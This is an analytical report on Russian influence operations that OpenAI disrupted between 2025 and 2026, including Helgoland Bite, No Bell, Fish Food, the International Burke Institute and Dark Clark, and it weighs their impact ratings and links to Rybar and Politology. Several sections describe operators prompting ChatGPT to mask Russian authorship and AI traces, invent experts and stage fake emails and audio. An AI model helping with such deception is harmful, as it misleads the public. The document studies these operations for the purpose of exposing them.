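In June 2025 OpenAI reported on Russian activity around the German election that February. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) is named after a Telegram channel, Nachhall von Helgoland ("Echo of Helgoland", after a German island in the North Sea), which presented itself as an independent local news source. The operators used ChatGPT to write short articles and comments in German about the election, and criticised the United States and NATO.

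The channel had 1,755 subscribers. An X account that also posted the operators' text had more than 27,000 followers and an AI-generated profile picture. The account supported the far-right AfD, and in one post it proposed that an AfD government set up a "DOGE ministry", named after Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in Washington, to assess politicians and reclaim expenses from those found unfit.

Some requests suggest that several people were involved. The users asked for German translations of short Russian texts that read like chat messages. Some seem to discuss when to post on social media, and others mention payments. The users also asked ChatGPT what was publicly known about certain bloggers and opposition activists in Germany and how to contact them. OpenAI did not report whether the users contacted any of them.

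The German site of the Pravda network regularly copied the Telegram channel's posts word for word. The network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM had already exposed it, and OpenAI calls it Moscow-linked. The copying does not prove that the same people ran the channel and the network, because the network could copy posts without consulting the channel's owner.

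OpenAI placed Helgoland Bite near the top of Category Two because it found little authentic engagement and no evidence of wide sharing. It attributed the accounts only to people who "appeared to originate from Russia". The X account had 27,000 followers, a considerable potential audience, but a follower count is a poor measure of how many people read the posts, and some followers may be fake.

Storm-1516, another Russian operation active during the election campaign, specialises in fabricated videos, often featuring supposed witnesses or whistleblowers. Its videos reached far larger audiences than Helgoland Bite. Shortly before the vote, videos circulated that appeared to show ballots for the AfD being destroyed, and German authorities identified them as fakes. In December 2025 the German government publicly blamed Russia for the influence campaign and summoned the Russian ambassador. By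 then VIGINUM had documented 77 Storm-1516 campaigns, dating from August 2023 to March 2025.

OpenAI's case study is therefore a poor measure of the scale of Russian interference in that election. It covers only people whom OpenAI caught using its models. An operator who hires an actor, or runs a freely available model on their own computer, leaves no trace in OpenAI's records. However, a larger audience does not prove a larger effect, and Recorded Future had doubted that Russian operations were changing how Germans voted.

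### No Bell and an expert who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two more operations aimed at Africa. Meta supplied the lead for one of them, which OpenAI named No Bell. It involved a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles and social media posts about African politics. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the operation's name is a pun on "Nobel". The user told the model that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

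The user normally wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager, including detailed comments on drafts. OpenAI did not say who employed the user or the manager.

Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One page, Kenya Watchtower, had previously been called Farmtown5, which suggests the operators bought it. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that Meta removed 37 accounts and 29 pages and traced the network to Russia. The most popular page that OpenAI mentions had about 3,000 followers.

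The long articles spread more widely. Many appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no record of him. His photograph matched one of a law student from St Petersburg on a Russian networking site. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline, including at least one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

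Most of the articles praised Russia or criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, but some took up local grievances. Three, for example, accused the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall of using its South African subsidiary to avoid export controls. The user asked the model to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. On a Ghanaian site, someone had removed the dashes from a finished article, leaving a garbled sentence.

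OpenAI rated No Bell at the low end of Category Four because mainstream news sites had published the articles. According to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, fake think tank websites also spread the material, and some of it appeared on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. MSN carries articles from many partner publications, so its readers may have seen an article that no Microsoft editor had chosen. The African editors, by contrast, seem to have accepted an expert whose credentials they could have disproved with a library search.

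### Fish Food and Rybar's plans for Africa

The other operation, Fish Food, had a far larger audience but a lower rating. OpenAI linked the operation's accounts to Rybar ("fisherman"), a pro-Kremlin network whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote most of their prompts in Russian and produced posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's brand on its website and social media accounts.

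Others appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection with Rybar. The main user generated comments in batches, and OpenAI found exact copies posted by accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world. Some of the Telegram accounts quoted one another, so readers might have mistaken posts from the same batch for a conversation. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached these accounts, which also posted material that did not come from its models. It is therefore unclear whether Rybar ran the accounts or only supplied them with text.

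For one batch, the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and the texts were not identical, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in views.

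The main user also asked ChatGPT to help with commercial proposals on Rybar's behalf. One document listed services for unnamed clients: running X and Telegram accounts, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of accounts to amplify them. Another document proposed what looked like an election interference team, apparently for Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts dealt with an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming street protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

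OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched these sales documents, and it does not report that any client had agreed to pay. The documents show that Rybar's representative was prepared to sell considerably more than Telegram posts.

OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three because its posts had spread widely across social media but no mainstream outlet had picked them up. No Bell had only 3,000 Facebook followers, but it rated higher because newspapers had published its articles and the scale depends little on audience size.

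The attribution is also stronger than for No Bell. The users' text appeared on Rybar's own channels, and one user drafted business plans in Rybar's name, so they almost certainly worked with the network. The same user promoted REST Media, an outlet that DFRLab had linked to Rybar in September 2025. OpenAI said that at least some of the accounts were probably in Russia, but it did not claim that the Russian state had directed them.

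In October 2024 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Rybar in connection with interference in American elections. Britain imposed sanctions on Rybar in December 2025, saying that Russia's Presidential Administration partly coordinated its work and that the state corporation Rostec helped to fund it. Rybar could receive state funding and also look for paying clients, so the British account is compatible with the proposals OpenAI found. But OpenAI's evidence does not show whether anyone in the Kremlin knew of the plans for Africa.

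## Front research institutes: the International Burke Institute and Dark Clark (August to October 2026)

The user behind No Bell published articles under the name of one invented scholar. In August and October 2026, OpenAI exposed two Russian operations built around front research institutes. One filled its website with other people's work. The other hired researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

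### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's investigation began with social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, describes users, very likely in Russia, who prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write comments, mostly in English. They told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. The comments appeared on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), which called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel.

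The institute published a "sovereignty index" and reports that compared countries by their scores. OpenAI judged that the index praised Russia and denigrated Western countries. A report on France, for example, claimed that a decade under President Macron had opened the country "like a safe" and that it was now being sold off in parts. Another report, however, said that the United States had the highest score in the world when Donald Trump arrived in Beijing, and that he then gave some of its autonomy away. Putting the United States at the top might make the ranking seem more neutral to readers.

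ChatGPT had not written the institute's articles or country reports. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the site's supposed experts, dated between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and others had the wrong author. The site credited an article by Yunas Samad of Bradford University to a professor at Nottingham. It also credited a Migration Policy Institute study to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and added her photograph. Kate Hooper co-wrote that study, so careless or automated matching of names could explain the mistake.

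Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the site credited Hooper after OpenAI published its findings. The magazine also contacted Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert. She said she had no connection with the institute and called the situation "really disturbing". Two other listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes all 34 copied articles as misattributed, but OpenAI reported wrong names on only some of them.

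An article the institute published about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the government of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens that Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so someone had probably put a Slavic text through a machine translator that left the word untranslated. The banned ChatGPT accounts show that people in Russia promoted the institute, and the mistranslation suggests that a speaker of Russian or another Slavic language also wrote some of what it published.

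*Le Monde* published its own investigation on the same day as OpenAI. Its headline, listed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* (2026), calls the institute "a real-fake Israeli think tank". The institute disputed the reporting and argued that a third party citing its publications or using its name is not in itself evidence of cooperation or a common purpose.

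Some of the text that users in Russia had generated appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo. On Substack, an account in the institute's name used such text to reply to other people's posts and ask them to follow it. Either the institute worked with these users or someone else was running accounts in its name, and the institute did not explain which in the statement that *Fortune* quoted. It also did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

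*Russian Influence Campaign, IBI*, from the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, calls the institute fictitious, but OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of people in Israel had represented it at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI could not determine how these people were connected with the institute or with the users in Russia. They may have been partners or paid representatives, or the operators may have deceived them too.

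Some of the same users also worked on Telegram channels. One wrote German posts for Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. One of these channels, American Observer, posed as an American outlet but used unnatural English, promising readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

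The institute's official accounts had few subscribers, and their posts typically got few views. The Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three because it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Those signs seem to come mainly from the Telegram channels, and only some of those channels mentioned the institute, so the institute alone would probably rate lower.

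### Dark Clark and the Social Research Center

On 8 October OpenAI followed this with *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers an Iranian operation and a Russian one called Dark Clark. The Russian operators targeted Latin American countries, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work concerned domestic politics.

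Dark Clark is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators used Clark's identity to hire, pay and direct local researchers. OpenAI believes the researchers acted in good faith.

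The best evidence that the operators controlled the centre comes from reports they wrote with ChatGPT, which discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). An outsider only watching the centre would have had no reason to make such decisions.

*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. The original research made the centre harder to expose than the Burke Institute, because a search engine can help trace a copied article to its source but won't reveal a problem with new work by a real researcher.

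It is less clear what the operators gained from the centre. Johnson describes it as a means of planting propaganda in news reports, while Lautman describes researchers doing legitimate work. The operators may have been building its reputation for later use. They didn't need a research centre for the two best-documented deceptions, in which they impersonated an education authority and a water company employee.

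The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes. However, Antoniuk reports that they also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They may have made other material without OpenAI's models.

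### From a false email to a politician's reaction

The operators reported that they began a deception in Peru in May 2026 by emailing schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They said the emails told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose followers massacred Polish civilians in the 1940s. Russian propagandists have long used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state.

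BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that the instructions reached schools on 21 May. They asked schools to spend 10 to 15 minutes honouring three Ukrainian political figures, as part of an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". The Ukrainian site takes its account from other outlets.

According to the operators, some schools held the events and sent back photographs. The operators then claimed to have placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. OpenAI found matching stories in both countries. The school event in Lima interested Polish newspapers because it concerned Bandera, and some of the stories included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

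The deception came to light about two months later, according to BlackSeaNews, after the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. The site also reports a similar deception in Ecuador, where schools received a false directive to hold a ceremony pledging loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the American security company Blackwater. Some schools complied, and the education minister condemned the incident.

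### The rumour about La Paz's water

During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a false audio recording of a supposed employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued an official denial, and Johnson links to it.

ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of the operation's recordings, but it is uncertain whether this was one of them. The clip depended more on its timing than on good writing. People who already expected a crackdown had reason to believe a leaked warning, and they could not easily check what a water company was planning. The denial shows that officials thought the rumour worth answering, but not how many people had heard it or whether anyone had started storing water.

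The operators had used false recordings before, including a clip that purported to show the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In March, Lupa Media's fact-checkers also examined a TikTok video with the false claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

### Does the evidence support Category Five?

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI put in Category Five. On Nimmo's scale, this category requires a celebrity or political candidate to amplify the material. The closest match is the reaction of the Polish member of the European Parliament, which meets the definition if the politician passed the story on to a new audience, but not if they merely answered a journalist's question. The newspaper stories alone would justify Category Four.

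Johnson explains the rating partly by the fact-checks and official denials. These show that a claim had spread, but they are not part of the definition of Category Five. Category Six, the highest rating, covers government action. Peru's education ministry issued a warning and schools reportedly held the events, but these are weak grounds for Category Six. The ministry was trying to stop the deception, and the school events came before the press coverage and were more material for the story than a result of it. Category Five is defensible, but mainly because of one politician's reaction.

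The evidence also has to show that the operators caused the events they described. OpenAI found that they took credit for things they had nothing to do with, and it warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could present as their own. Social Design Agency had similar reasons to inflate its results, but these operators claimed credit for entire events.

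OpenAI found the press coverage itself, so it did not have to rely on the operators' word for it. But the coverage does not establish who sent the emails, and someone who had read about the school events could have claimed responsibility afterwards. A draft of the email in the operators' ChatGPT history would largely settle the matter. So would a report that called the instructions fake before the ministry's warning, when few outsiders could have known they were. Without such evidence, the rating could change, as it did for Stop News when the supposed partnerships proved fictitious.

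OpenAI's single rating for Dark Clark also hides differences within the operation. The Peruvian story may have reached Category Five while other fakes went almost unnoticed. Nimmo advises rating each episode separately. In the same report, OpenAI gave the Iranian operation two ratings, Category Four for its articles and Category Two for its social media comments. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake social media accounts.

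The rating is an even poorer measure of AI's contribution, since the operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports that the public never saw. Without ChatGPT, they could still have sent a false email to schools in Lima, though they might have needed more time or better Spanish. OpenAI thought both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

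Comparisons with earlier ratings also need care. Unlike the 2024 rating for Doppelganger, the Dark Clark rating includes activity that OpenAI often knew about only because the operators described it to ChatGPT. They mentioned emails, recordings and news stories that OpenAI would otherwise have had little chance of finding. Dark Clark may have been more successful than earlier Russian operations, but OpenAI also knew far more about what the operators were doing.

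### Signs pointing to Politology

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to an agency or organisation, but it found signs pointing to Politology, also called La Compania, a Russian political influence organisation that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

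Employees of Politology might well look up what outsiders knew about their organisation and include its work in their reports, but a rival or subcontractor might do the same, especially one already claiming other people's work. BlackSeaNews states that Politology ran the campaign, which goes further than OpenAI's finding.

*The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper, received leaked files about Politology and shared them with Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of threatened or murdered journalists. Forbidden Stories' *Secret documents reveal Russia’s foreign influence strategy across three continents* draws on 76 documents totalling 1,431 pages. They show that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, took over Politology after Prigozhin's death in August 2023.

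*Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes how the takeover worked. In December 2023 the SVR arranged a meeting with Politology's head, Sergey Mashkevich, to set up a secret funding channel. One question in a document prepared for the meeting was how Politology could make its spending of the money look normal to Russian regulators. Five days later, two companies signed a contract. The SVR was to send money to one, which would pass it to the other in amounts small enough to avoid attention.

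This evidence for SVR funding is detailed and does not depend only on the leak. Forbidden Stories received the document about the meeting separately, and iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) reports that sources in European intelligence agencies confirmed the takeover. According to the internal accounts, Politology spent more than $7.3 million between January and September 2024. In August, it paid $340,000 to place 516 articles, an average of about $660 each.

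Politology had also worked in two of Dark Clark's target countries, Argentina and Bolivia. Africanews' *Russian spy agency takes over Wagner operations in Africa* (2026) lists both among the places where Politology deployed teams in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 seven of its specialists went to La Paz to help President Luis Arce, and they planned an office for 15 to 20 people. The project failed, and Layan and colleagues report that the seven have since moved elsewhere. By the time of the water rumour in May 2026, Arce was in prison and a different government was in power, so Politology's earlier support for him does not rule out its involvement.

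The overlap in countries and methods suggests a possible link between Politology and Dark Clark. Politology paid for graffiti in Angola, and Dark Clark's operators claimed graffiti in Buenos Aires. But graffiti and paid articles are common tools, and most of the leaked files end in November 2024, about a year and a half before the deceptions in Peru and Bolivia. The files can show what Politology could do, but not who worked for it in 2026.

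### The subscriptions in the Central African Republic

Better evidence that Politology staff used ChatGPT comes from Africa. *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude*, published by All Eyes on Wagner in July 2026, describes invoices that investigators obtained for ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May of that year. Each subscription cost a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a building of tourist apartments in central Madrid, but the email addresses led to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic.

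One of the ChatGPT invoices was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the country's capital. Media affiliated with Politology had been attacking him since March. This makes it less likely that the account the investigators found was a private one unrelated to Tevosyan's work.

All Eyes on Wagner shared the invoices with OpenAI, which linked them to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended those accounts. The users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. Anthropic said it was investigating the account. The findings show that someone in a senior local position at Politology paid for Western AI tools, but they do not show that the SVR ordered or approved the subscriptions.

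Lautman points out that nobody has established a link between these accounts and Dark Clark. Both groups used ChatGPT for office work, but so do many unrelated people, so this similarity proves little. OpenAI has records of both groups and could compare their payment cards, recovery email addresses, devices and login patterns. A match would be much stronger evidence of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology than questions about the organisation are.

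The Social Research Center's staff presumably have messages from Mia Clark and records of their wages, which might also lead investigators to the companies in the leaked contract or to others that Politology uses. More recent internal documents could name the centre or the superior who received the reports. The leaked files show that the SVR funded Politology and set its priorities, but not that it approved each deception, so investigators would still need separate evidence that it knew about the emails to schools or the water recording.
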